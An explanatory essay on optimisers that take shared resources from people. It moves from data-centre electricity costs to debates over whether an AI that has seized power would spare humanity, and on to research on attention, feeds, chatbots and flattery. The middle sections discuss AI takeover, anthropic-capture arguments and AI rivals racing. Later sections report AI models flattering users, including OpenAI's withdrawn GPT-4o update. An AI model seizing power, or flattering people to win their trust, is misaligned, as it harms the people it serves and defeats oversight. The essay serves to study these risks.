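While it lasts, the memory shortage also benefits households on a tight grid. According to the IEA outlook, scarce chip packaging, memory and power equipment limit its projection for data-centre electricity use. These shortages act like the hospital's 90 theatre slots, which kept the rota program from using up the last bedside hours. When manufacturers relieve the memory shortage, the pressure on electricity will probably increase.

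### Who decides who pays

People can bear the costs of data centres they had no say in, as in Maryland. The state's consumer advocate, David Lapp, said "hardly any" of the data centres driving up costs are in the state. But in May 2026 he told federal regulators that PJM's rules assign Maryland customers $2 billion of the capital cost of transmission lines for data centres, which he expects to add about $1.6 billion to their bills over ten years. These figures come from Lapp's office, and his job is to argue for customers.

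The rules on who pays for new supply can change. PJM first proposed to share the cost of its new supply among all the customers in each zone. On 29 September the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees regional power markets, accepted the plan but suspended it for five months because its way of sharing costs might be unjust. The Department of Energy told FERC that large users must pay for the power plants they need, "not American households". A month later PJM filed a new version that bases the charges on the growth of large loads. In late November, advocates from five states asked FERC to postpone the auction set for 9 to 15 December, which Monitoring Analytics had warned could add another $5 billion to $10 billion in costs. PJM's board refused to delay it and said buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable.

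This case is very different from the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The resource premise holds, since data centres and households compete when electricity supply is tight, and nothing in the firms' objective makes them stop for the households' sake. But the households have mostly lost money, which a refund or a new rule can give back. The data-centre companies also pay for what they take, wait for a connection and need permits. Their behaviour under those limits gives little evidence of how an optimiser that could get around them would behave.

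By late July 2026, large users in Texas had asked to connect 474 GW of demand to the grid, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90 per cent of the requests came from data centres. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered a pause on grid approvals for new large data centres until the state had audited them. *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026) reported on 5 August that ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, had delayed its review of a first group of projects called Batch Zero. In September Abbott extended the pause to the state's environmental permits, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. He also said that legislators would work to end financial incentives for data centres in their next session.

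The audit may show how much of the demand is real. In September, Batch Zero had 362 projects with requests totalling 191.8 GW, about double the record demand, and ERCOT had left out another 373 projects. KERA News' *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) explains that developers must prove they are ready to build, for instance with a lease or a property deed. In a separate survey, ERCOT is asking 461 data centres about their water, cooling, finances and ownership. It planned to present the results in December.

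The pause has drawbacks too. Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, called the survey "very, very intrusive" and thinks it may drive developers away. Officials said the pause could affect ERCOT's next long-term forecast, which planners use to decide what to build (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). A developer who gives up on Texas can apply in Pennsylvania or Ohio, where PJM is already short of power. Texans would then protect their own bills while PJM customers in Maryland might pay some of the cost.

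## Whether abundant sunlight and matter would spare what an optimiser ignores

The shortages of electricity, water and memory chips are local or temporary, and a far more capable optimiser could get its energy and metal elsewhere. The abundance argument, which is popular with people who want AI development to go faster, is based on this idea. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts (TW), and the Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of that (the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of its orbit). So a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than any person, would lose almost nothing by taking the rest and leaving the Earth alone.

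People who make this argument accept that humans and the optimiser could use the same sunlight and matter, but they think our share is too small to be worth taking.

### A billionaire's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the book that the *If Anyone Builds It* website accompanies, replied in 2024 with a comparison. The French businessman Bernard Arnault had about $170 billion, and 4.5 parts in ten billion of that is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send $77 to a stranger who asks for it, but he won't, because his wealth gives him no reason to. Similarly, a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) has slightly less energy for its goals if it leaves a gap for the Earth, and it gets nothing in return if it cares about nothing on the Earth.

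Arnault does give large sums to charity, as critics pointed out, but to causes he has chosen, which is Yudkowsky's point. A better objection is that people would be asking to keep something they already have, which most of us find harder to refuse than a request for a gift. But an optimiser would treat the two requests differently only if it gave some weight to what others already own, and the abundance argument was supposed to work without that concern.

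Leaving a gap in the collectors for the Earth's sunlight wouldn't be enough either, because the collectors give off the energy they use as heat. If they orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does, this heat reaches the Earth as infrared radiation about as strong as present sunlight. Together with the normal sunlight coming through the gap, it would roughly double the energy the Earth receives, so the Earth would also need a heat shield. The shield would take few resources compared with everything else such a system builds, but someone would have to want to build it.

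Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives two more reasons why a system might not spare people. First, it could burn them as fuel. If I remember correctly, he estimates that a square metre of living things holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight collector gathers in a day. A system can burn the living things and also collect the sunlight, so the Sun's far larger supply of energy doesn't protect them. Second, people who have built one superintelligent system might build another, and killing them may be easier than watching them.

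### What sparing people would cost

The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under Soares's post that this needs numbers. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. Sparing people would mainly delay the system, because the fastest possible industrial growth would wreck the climate. He thinks the delay from keeping the Earth livable would be closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), estimating that the delay would probably be under a month and would lose the system well under a billionth of its long-run resources.

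A rough calculation supports them. The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at nearly the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies up to about 16 billion light-years away, and that distance shrinks by about one light-year for every year of delay. The reachable volume therefore shrinks by about 3 parts in 16 billion a year, so a month's delay would lose about one part in 60 billion of it.

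Greenblatt accepts that if AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. So he and Yudkowsky agree about an optimiser that gives people no weight, but disagree about one that gives them a tiny weight. Christiano says that when sparing people takes so few resources, even a slight preference for or against them matters more than the resources.

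### What a tiny weight buys

How much a value receives when its weight is small depends on the shape of the objective. Suppose an optimiser divides the Sun's output between people, who get a fraction f and have weight w, and everything else, which gets 1 − f and has weight 1 − w.

With a logarithmic objective, each doubling of a value's share adds the same amount to its score:

score = w log f + (1 − w) log(1 − f)

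A little more for people adds w/f to the score for each unit, and a little more for everything else adds (1 − w)/(1 − f). The optimiser does best when these are equal, which happens at f = w. The share therefore equals the weight, and even a minute share of the Sun's output is a lot of energy:

| Weight on people | Power they receive | What it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 380 million TW | About 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth |
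| 4.5 in ten billion | About 170,000 TW | The Earth's present sunlight |
| One in a trillion | 380 TW | About 19 times present human energy use |
| Two in a million billion | 0.8 TW | The 100 watts that each human body runs on |

With a linear objective, every unit adds the same amount, however many units a value already has:

score = w f + (1 − w)(1 − f)

Moving a unit from people to everything else changes the score by 1 − 2w, where w is the weight on people. That is positive whenever w is below one half, so the optimiser moves everything. People get nothing whether their weight is one in a million or 49 per cent.

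A third kind of objective puts a limited value on people's survival. A reader of Redwood Research's notes gives an example in which the AI system loses 1 point for each person it kills, gains 10 for giving people a star to use and gains 1,000 for using a star itself. It would lose eight billion points by killing eight billion people, as many as it could gain by using eight million stars, so it would give up the Sun to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star beyond what they need to survive, because it gets a hundred times as many points from using the star itself. People would survive but have almost no say in the future.

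So "the AI might care a little" is too vague to settle the matter. A slight concern could protect the Earth, or only the people on it. Redwood Research points out that a system with a very weak motive might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. Preserving the Earth takes the most resources of these options, and running people as software takes the least, perhaps a trillionth of all resources. In the table, a weight of one in a trillion provides plenty of energy for lamps and machines but only about 1/450 of the sunlight the Earth gets now.

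### Where a tiny weight might come from

Christiano expects many kinds of mind to care a little. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks AI systems will also have messy preferences, and that nobody has a convincing model of an AI mind that would certainly not care at all. Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, agreed with nearly all of this.

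Soares replies that making an AI system care a tiny bit about people, in a way that survives as it gets smarter, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values. He thinks it moderately likely that a system will care about something *like* humans. But people who decide to protect nature might also change it, for example to end the suffering of wild animals, and an AI system could do the same to us. If it prefers an improved copy of humanity, its concern won't save us. This is a strong reply to the logarithmic case, because a millionth of the Sun's output won't help us if the optimiser uses it for the wrong thing.

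Another reader of *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests a kind of concern that avoids this problem. A system trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings, including weak ones. It would leave people alone because they are already there, without wanting to create more people or having a favourite version of humanity. Such a rule limits what the system may do to others, so it doesn't have to compete with the system's other goals for resources. Whether training would produce it is an open question.

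A different hope is that the system would spare people because someone might be watching. An AI that has just taken over can't be certain that it is in the real world. It might be in a simulation run by someone who wants to see how it treats its creators. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, defends a version of this idea, which he traces to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and which Nick Bostrom later called anthropic capture. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, tells such a system that there are "several instrumental reasons" not to exterminate humanity.

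If sparing people means giving up a billionth of everything the system hopes to control, and it sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that someone will reward it for sparing them, the reward has to be worth only a millionth of everything. The weak point is the one-in-a-thousand estimate, because the system could equally imagine a watcher who rewards the opposite behaviour, and if it thinks both are equally likely, they cancel out. The argument needs a reason to think that merciful watchers are more common. Shulman mentions the more ordinary version, in which the system is unsure how other powerful beings would respond. Soares wrote a separate essay against relying on decision theory in this way.

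Estimates of how likely any of this is differ widely. Redwood Research puts the chance that the AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive at around 85 per cent, counting both concern and trade with others who care. The reader who gave the example with stars puts it at 10 to 15 per cent at most. He assigns about 1 per cent to concern learned in training and 5 to 10 per cent to trade with aliens, who would have to mind the loss of humans in particular and not accept a trillion other happy beings as a replacement. Both sets of numbers are guesses, and experiments on present AI systems could tell us little about a system in which even a trillionth part of its motives matters.

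### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some people expect the optimiser to spare us because it would gain by trading with us. They usually cite comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo made famous. You have a comparative advantage in a product if you give up less of other things to make it than your trading partner does.

Say a person can bake 2 loaves or write 2 songs in an hour, while a machine can bake 60 loaves or write 30 songs. The machine is better at both, but it gives up 2 loaves for each song it writes, while the person gives up only 1, so the person has a comparative advantage in songs. In an eight-hour day, the person could bake 16 loaves, or write 16 songs and trade them for 1.5 loaves each, which brings in 24 loaves. The machine's owner also gains, because each song takes 1.5 loaves to buy and the machine would give up 2 to write it.

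In 2024, the economics writer Noah Smith accepted that AI might become better than people at every task, but used the principle of comparative advantage to argue that most people could still have well-paid jobs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay from the same year, replies that the principle rests on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world so different from the one it was developed for.

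In the example with loaves, suppose a better machine can write 6,000 songs in an hour and still bake 60 loaves. It can now write 100 songs in the time it takes to bake one loaf, so a person can trade a day's songs for at most 0.16 loaves. A person who has a field of wheat can go back to baking and still have 16 loaves a day, so trade has done no harm, but a person without a field starves. Comparative advantage guarantees that willing traders do at least as well as they would on their own, but how well they would do on their own depends on the land, sunlight and tools they still have.

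The debate in 2025 centred on this gap. Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI will not make labor worthless*, expects good wages because people and AI systems are imperfect substitutes, technology and capital make workers more productive, and the humans who own AI systems will spend some of the proceeds on things that people make. When a commenter objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat, he agreed, and called his case plausible and supported by history but "not a mathematical deduction". In *What about the horses*, a follow-up a few weeks later, he noted that some critics accepted his literal claim but still thought that wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. Dillon, in *On comparative advantage and AGI*, adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

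Matthew Barnett works out how wages could fall that far in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). In his model, output depends on labour, capital such as factories and roads, and land, which nobody can make more of. AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. If labour has an exponent of 0.6, capital 0.3 and land 0.1, the wage changes like this when there is a thousand times more labour:

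- If capital stays the same, the wage falls to about 6 per cent of its old level (1,000 to the power −0.4).
- If capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls to about half (1,000 to the power −0.1), because of the fixed supply of land.

Better technology can make up for this, and in the second case it only has to double productivity. Barnett therefore thinks wages may rise for many years. But he expects innovation to reach physical limits eventually, since growth of just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. After that, more AI labour pushes wages down. In a world where everybody works for pay, hunger sets a floor on wages, because workers who can't afford food die and labour becomes scarcer. AI workers remove that floor, because a machine that does a person's job on 20 watts can undercut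 a human body that needs 100. He guesses the chance of wages falling below subsistence is one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

Like Restrepo's guarantee on wages, his argument assumes that everyone obeys the law. A stronger party could take what it wants instead of buying it. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlers in America, who could have traded with the people already living there. In many places the land was worth more to the settlers than anything its owners could produce, so the settlers took it.

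The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model trades only while trade brings in more than force would. If an optimiser gains 1 unit a year from trading with people and could gain 20 a year from their land and sunlight, taking these adds 19 a year. It would recover the losses from a conflict that uses up 100 units in a little over five years, and from one that uses up 1,000 in more than fifty. Many small countries survive next to strong ones because war is expensive, and supporters of the trade argument are right that this protects them even if their neighbours aren't kind. But that protection weakens as the gap in power grows. At the extreme, Soares argues, a capable enough system could use a person's atoms to build a better trading partner.

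### How much energy the Earth can take

Competition for the Sun's output is a distant prospect, but the Earth would become crowded much sooner, and the limit there is heat. People use about 20 TW, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 TW of sunlight, roughly 6,000 times as much. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, or about tenfold a century, it would equal the absorbed sunlight in some 380 years. At 30 per cent a year, a common benchmark for explosive growth, it would take 33 years.

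The Earth would become uninhabitable long before then. It loses heat by radiating it to space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature, and it currently radiates like an object at 255 degrees above absolute zero. If human activity adds heat equal to a fraction h of the absorbed sunlight, the temperature has to rise by about 255 × ((1 + h)^¼ − 1) degrees to restore the balance.

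| Heat added, compared with absorbed sunlight | Energy use, compared with today | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% growth | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 180 | 16 | 0.6 °C |
| 10% | 600 times | 280 | 24 | 6 °C |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 380 | 33 | 48 °C |

These warming figures leave out feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, so the real rise would be larger. The figures also leave out greenhouse gases, which cause far more warming today than waste heat does (about 0.01 °C).

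The years are calculated from an assumed growth rate and are not a forecast. An economy can grow without using more energy if it gets more out of each unit, and nobody has seen energy use grow by 30 per cent a year for decades on end. The warming also depends on the source of the energy. A solar panel on the ground adds little heat because it mostly uses sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, although a dark panel on bright sand adds some. Fusion, fission and sunlight beamed down from space add all their energy as extra heat. An optimiser that uses only sunlight already reaching the ground avoids most of the warming but competes with crops and forests for the light.

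Either way, the optimiser could keep expanding after people had to stop. Many machines work at 63 °C, roughly the average surface temperature in the last row, but wheat and people could not survive it. The optimiser could also cool the planet with a sunshade in space, but crops would then get less sunlight.

This fits Christiano's view that rapid industrial growth wrecking the climate is a more important and more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. It also means that people's survival depends on what happens on Earth in the first decades, while most of the energy that the abundance argument relies on is still out of reach.

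### Whether the Earth or space comes first

The abundance argument would be stronger if an optimiser moved into space before it had filled the Earth. The obstacle is that space lacks factories. People mine Australia and not the asteroids because the mines, roads and workers are already here, and an AI system would begin with the same advantage on the Earth. Energy is not the obstacle, since lifting a kilogram clear of the Earth's gravity takes at least 63 million joules, about as much as a square metre of the Earth absorbs from the Sun in three days.

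Whether the Earth or space fills up first depends on how fast industry can grow in each. In this example, industry in space starts at a millionth of the size of industry on the Earth, and industry on the Earth and its energy use both grow by 30 per cent a year.

| Time for space industry to double | Years until it overtakes the Earth | Energy use on the Earth by then | Warming from waste heat |
|---|---|---|---|
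| One year | 32 | About 4,500 times today's | About 38 °C |
| Six months | 12 | About 25 times today's | About 0.3 °C |

In the first case, the Earth is ruined before space matters much, while in the second, most industry has left the Earth before the heat becomes serious. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, since no one has built a factory in space that can copy itself.

Even a quick move into space wouldn't make the optimiser stop expanding on the Earth. It can expand in both places at once, and a factory on the Earth is still worth building if it yields more than it uses. But the quick move does mean that the optimiser would lose little by restraining itself. In the second case, an optimiser that cared slightly about people could limit its energy use on the Earth to 60 times the present level, the first row of the heat table. Its energy use in space would overtake its use on the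 Earth before it reached that limit, so sparing people would delay it by about a month.

### Impatience and rivals

A patient optimiser with no rivals loses almost nothing from a month's delay, but Redwood Research lists cases where that changes. An impatient system gives less weight to later results. If it discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, it loses nearly 1 per cent of everything from the same delay, hundreds of millions of times the one part in 60 billion that the patient system loses. Greenblatt adds that impatient systems would also care less about taking over and be more willing to make deals with people. A system might also never act on a tiny motive, as people often fail to do things they hardly care about.

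An AI system that delays can also lose resources to rivals. Suppose two AI systems have equal amounts of industry, each doubling every month, and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one waits a month for the sake of people on Earth, it ends up half the size of the other and gets a third of the total instead of half. It loses a third of its share, although the total is almost unchanged. Christiano considers this kind of conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Even two systems that both cared slightly about people could ruin the Earth unless they could agree to wait and each could check that the other was waiting.

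Redwood Research puts the chance that these problems defeat a small motive at around 20 per cent, which leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After allowing for stronger motives, it estimates a 15 per cent chance that industrial growth kills everyone after a takeover. Including deaths from the takeover itself and from systems that want to harm people raises the chance of extinction to about 25 per cent, and the expected death toll is about half of all people. Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. His estimates assume that AI systems have already seized power, which he expects to leave people with little influence over the future even if they all survive.

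## Human attention, time and trust

An optimiser that left the Earth all its sunlight could still use up people's time. Industry can build more solar collectors and mines, but it can't add hours to the day. Platforms, chatbots and employers already compete for those hours. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that more than five billion people use social media for an average of over two hours a day.

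Time, attention and trust can each be the input that a specified and an omitted value share, but they follow different rules.

*Time.* If someone is awake for 16 hours and spends x of them with a service, y hours remain for everything else:

x + y = 16

If x and y together fill the 16 waking hours of a day, each added hour of x takes an hour from y. A washing machine can shorten the chores within y, and medicine can add years to a life, but neither changes the daily total.

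*Attention.* Within those hours, a person can attend to only so much. If messages of two kinds arrive in numbers n₁ and n₂ and each takes a₁ or a₂ units of attention, then

a₁n₁ + a₂n₂ ≤ A

where A is all the attention the person has. This limit leaves more room than the one on time, because a clearer message lowers a, and a filter lowers n.

Trust is a stock that depends on past conduct. If T is its level on a scale from 0 to 1, a year of honest dealing might raise it to T + b(1 − T), and a year of exploitation might lower it to T(1 − d), where b and d set how fast trust grows and shrinks. Neither formula includes trust in anyone else, so a patient can trust a doctor more without trusting the pharmacist less.

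### Who pays for information

The economist Herbert Simon treated attention as a scarce resource in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971). In a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), he describes neighbours who bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit. He writes that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, and that a world rich in information is likewise poor in attention, because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it.

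He added that most of the burden falls on recipients. If a newsletter takes half an hour to write and two minutes to read, 10,000 readers spend about 333 hours on it in total, while the writer bears only the half hour.

Simon also proposed that a new information system reduces the demand on people's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. An assistant meets this condition if it reads 50 emails that would have taken its owner 100 minutes and writes a summary that takes ten minutes to read. If it also sends 50 long emails to the owner's colleagues, it may not meet the condition for the office as a whole.

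### When exploiting trust pays

Suppose a firm's yearly profit is its customers' trust multiplied by what it earns per visit. An honest firm earns 1 per visit, and each year its customers' trust rises by a tenth of the gap between its current level and 1. A firm that exploits its customers earns 1.5 per visit but loses a fifth of their trust each year. Both firms start with a trust of 0.5.

| Year | Honest firm's trust | Its total profit so far | Exploitative firm's trust | Its total profit so far |
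|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 1.65 | 0.32 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.26 | 2.21 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 2.95 | 0.20 | 2.52 |

The honest firm is ahead in profit after four years, so profit and trust don't conflict for an owner who plans that far ahead. They do conflict for a manager whose bonus depends on the first two years.

This result holds only if customers notice the exploitation. If they mistake it for good service, their trust grows just as it does in the honest firm, and the exploitative firm earns 50% more than the honest one every year, for a total of 4.43 after five years. Most of the evidence on flattery by AI systems concerns this case.

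### What an added hour displaces

An hour spent on an app comes out of some other activity, and whether the person loses by it depends on which one. Suppose a person values an hour on the app at 5 points, an hour of watching television alone at 4 and an hour with friends at 12. If the hour on the app replaces an hour of television, the person gains 1 point. If it replaces 40 minutes of television and 20 minutes with friends, the person gives up about 6.7 points to gain 5, a net loss of about 1.7.

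Asking people what they would have done without a service is unreliable. It is better to take the service away from some people at random and see what replaces it.

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited 2,743 Facebook users through advertisements on the site and asked each how much money they would need to give it up for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. They randomly chose a group from the 61 per cent who would do it for less than $102, paid them to deactivate their accounts, and compared them with the rest of that 61 per cent.

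Deactivating Facebook freed about an hour a day for the average person. People's other online activity also fell, and they watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. So Facebook had been displacing both the low-value and the high-value activity in the example above.

People in the deactivated group reported slightly greater well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations (SD). Their political views became less polarised, but they knew less about the news. They used Facebook much less after the experiment ended and put a lower price on it than before. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual way of valuing a free service, by asking what people would need to be paid to give it up, may overstate its benefits.

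The experiment left out anyone who wanted more than $102 to stay off Facebook, which probably excluded many of the people who valued it most. Facebook may also be unusually unpleasant in the weeks before an election. But a later trial that kept people off Facebook or Instagram for an extra five weeks found a similar gain of about 0.05 SD.

### Minutes that people didn't mean to spend

A person may spend two hours a day on a phone and be glad of it, so displaced time alone is a poor measure of harm. A second experiment, first reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), separates the time people want to spend on their phones from the time they regret.

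They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and had them install an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They then tried two interventions:

- *Payment.* For three weeks, some people received $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, these people still used the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that social media use forms a habit.
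- *Limits.* Others could set their own daily limit for each app, to take effect the next day. Nobody paid them to do so, but 89 per cent set limits, and use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks.

People paid for a tool that only blocks things they want to do because they expected to break their own plans. From both results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that without self-control problems people would have used these apps for 48 fewer minutes a day, or 31 per cent less. The remaining use is what people would have chosen in advance.

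Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 40 per cent wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, while 42 per cent wanted no change.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs each person only $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. At 48 minutes of overuse a day, that is about 27 cents an hour. The amount is low because people enjoy most of the hours they later regret, though less than they would have enjoyed what they had planned to do. By comparison, estimates of what single platforms are worth to American consumers range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

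The gains in well-being were also small. The payment group improved by 0.09 SD, mainly because its members concentrated better and were less distracted. The limit group's gain of 0.04 SD was not statistically significant, and neither group became measurably happier, less depressed or less anxious.

These figures come from adults with an average age of 34, early in the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. Adjusting the sample to match the American population raised the estimate of overuse, so 31 per cent may be too low. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, and expect a phone setting that nobody mentions to have less effect.

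### What fills the ten slots

A feed can direct attention to the wrong things without taking any more of the user's time. The first screens hold perhaps ten posts, so an angry post there takes the place of a friendlier one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content-ranking example uses this setting, and there is now evidence from a real platform.

Many platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to engage with them. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Engagement is the specified value, and the omitted values include whether the user would say, on reflection, that the post was worth seeing.

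Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement and user satisfaction diverge in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected and hid the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

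Compared with the list of recent tweets, the ranked list differed like this:

| Measure | Difference, in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

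Users liked the ranked list slightly better for tweets in general, so engagement has some use as a proxy for what they value. It fails for political tweets, where the ranking selected ones that users wanted less than those they would have seen without it. Tests at Twitter had already found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked list, so the ranking increased use while showing people political tweets they valued less.

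Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see, out of about twenty. It was less angry and less partisan. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

The new list was therefore a better proxy for what users say they want, but it omitted the value of hearing from people you disagree with. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without increasing the number of tweets from the reader's own side. Users gave up nothing they had said they wanted, so the ranking had slack.

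The participants were younger than Twitter users as a whole and more likely to be Democrats, and they judged each tweet at only one point in time. Guess and colleagues, who changed the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 election, found no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. The ranking clearly changes what people see, but its effect on their beliefs is less certain.

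### Chatbots and loneliness

Some people use chatbots as companions, so chatbots can compete with human company as well as with other uses of time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial on this by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI.

Researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each to one of nine groups. Some people typed, some spoke to a neutral voice and others spoke to a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. The groups also differed in whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

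At the end of the study, people were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Every group had a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as holidays or the season, caused either change.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the finding people usually quote, but it doesn't establish that longer use caused these outcomes, because the researchers chose each person's voice and topic but not their number of minutes. Someone whose month was going badly may have both talked to the chatbot more and seen friends less.

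Displaced time can't explain much of it either. The average person spent 5.3 minutes a day on the chatbot, about half of one per cent of a waking day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. If such short use reduced socialising, it must have done so in some other way, for instance by making people feel less need for company.

The trial gives stronger evidence about design, because the researchers assigned it at random. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day, while those who typed spent 4.4. At the same usage time, people who spoke were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, but this advantage shrank with longer use. A developer who chose the engaging voice to keep people talking could therefore push some of them towards the heavier use at which its benefits disappear.

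The trial's short sessions also provide little evidence about people who rely on companion apps. Users spend about four times as long on these apps as on general assistants such as ChatGPT, and 71.5 per cent of the participants had never tried a companion app.

### Answers that flatter

Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, can help a service gain trust while making its advice worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this.

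They first compared how often 11 AI models and people approve of what a user has done. Across nearly 11,600 prompts, the models approved 49 per cent more often. One set of prompts came from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked 2,000 cases in which the forum had judged the writer to be at fault, and the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

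Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effects of such approval. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 10 per cent less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. In the imagined quarrels, flattered people were 21 to 28 per cent less willing. In letters to the other person, half of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

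People still rated the flattering version's answers as better, trusted it 6 to 9 per cent more, and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. A system trained on users' ratings would learn to flatter because users rate flattering answers higher.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of flattery. In the live chat, the researchers told the other version to treat the user's conduct as unreasonable and unjustified. A balanced adviser falls between the two, so switching from a balanced adviser to a flattering one would probably change people less. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

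The loss here arises because users can't tell good advice from approval, so trust grows as it did for the undetected exploitative firm. Honesty and trust don't compete for a fixed resource, as activities compete for the hours in a day. Some of the harm also falls on someone outside the conversation, the friend or relative who never gets the apology, and even a fully satisfied user would have no reason to report it.

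Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest in a preprint that preferences might shift once people can see the flattery, just as we stop trusting a friend whose praise turns out to be insincere. Something like this happened in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything its users said. Users mocked it in public, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company said afterwards that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Small user trials before the release had looked good.

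So users did punish flattery, but only when it was so blatant that it was funny. The version of GPT-4o that Cheng and colleagues tested dated from November 2024, months before the faulty update, and it already sided with people a forum had judged to be wrong.

### Persuasion and machine-written text

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system doesn't protect them much. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a reply came from an AI system and others that a person had written it. Those who were told it came from AI trusted the source less, but the reply changed their view of the quarrel just as much. Gallegos and colleagues (2026) likewise found that labelling messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive.

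Persuasion doesn't have to harm the person persuaded. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an AI system argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average and was still lower two months later. Whether this exploits people or serves them depends on how accurate the arguments are, not how persuasive.

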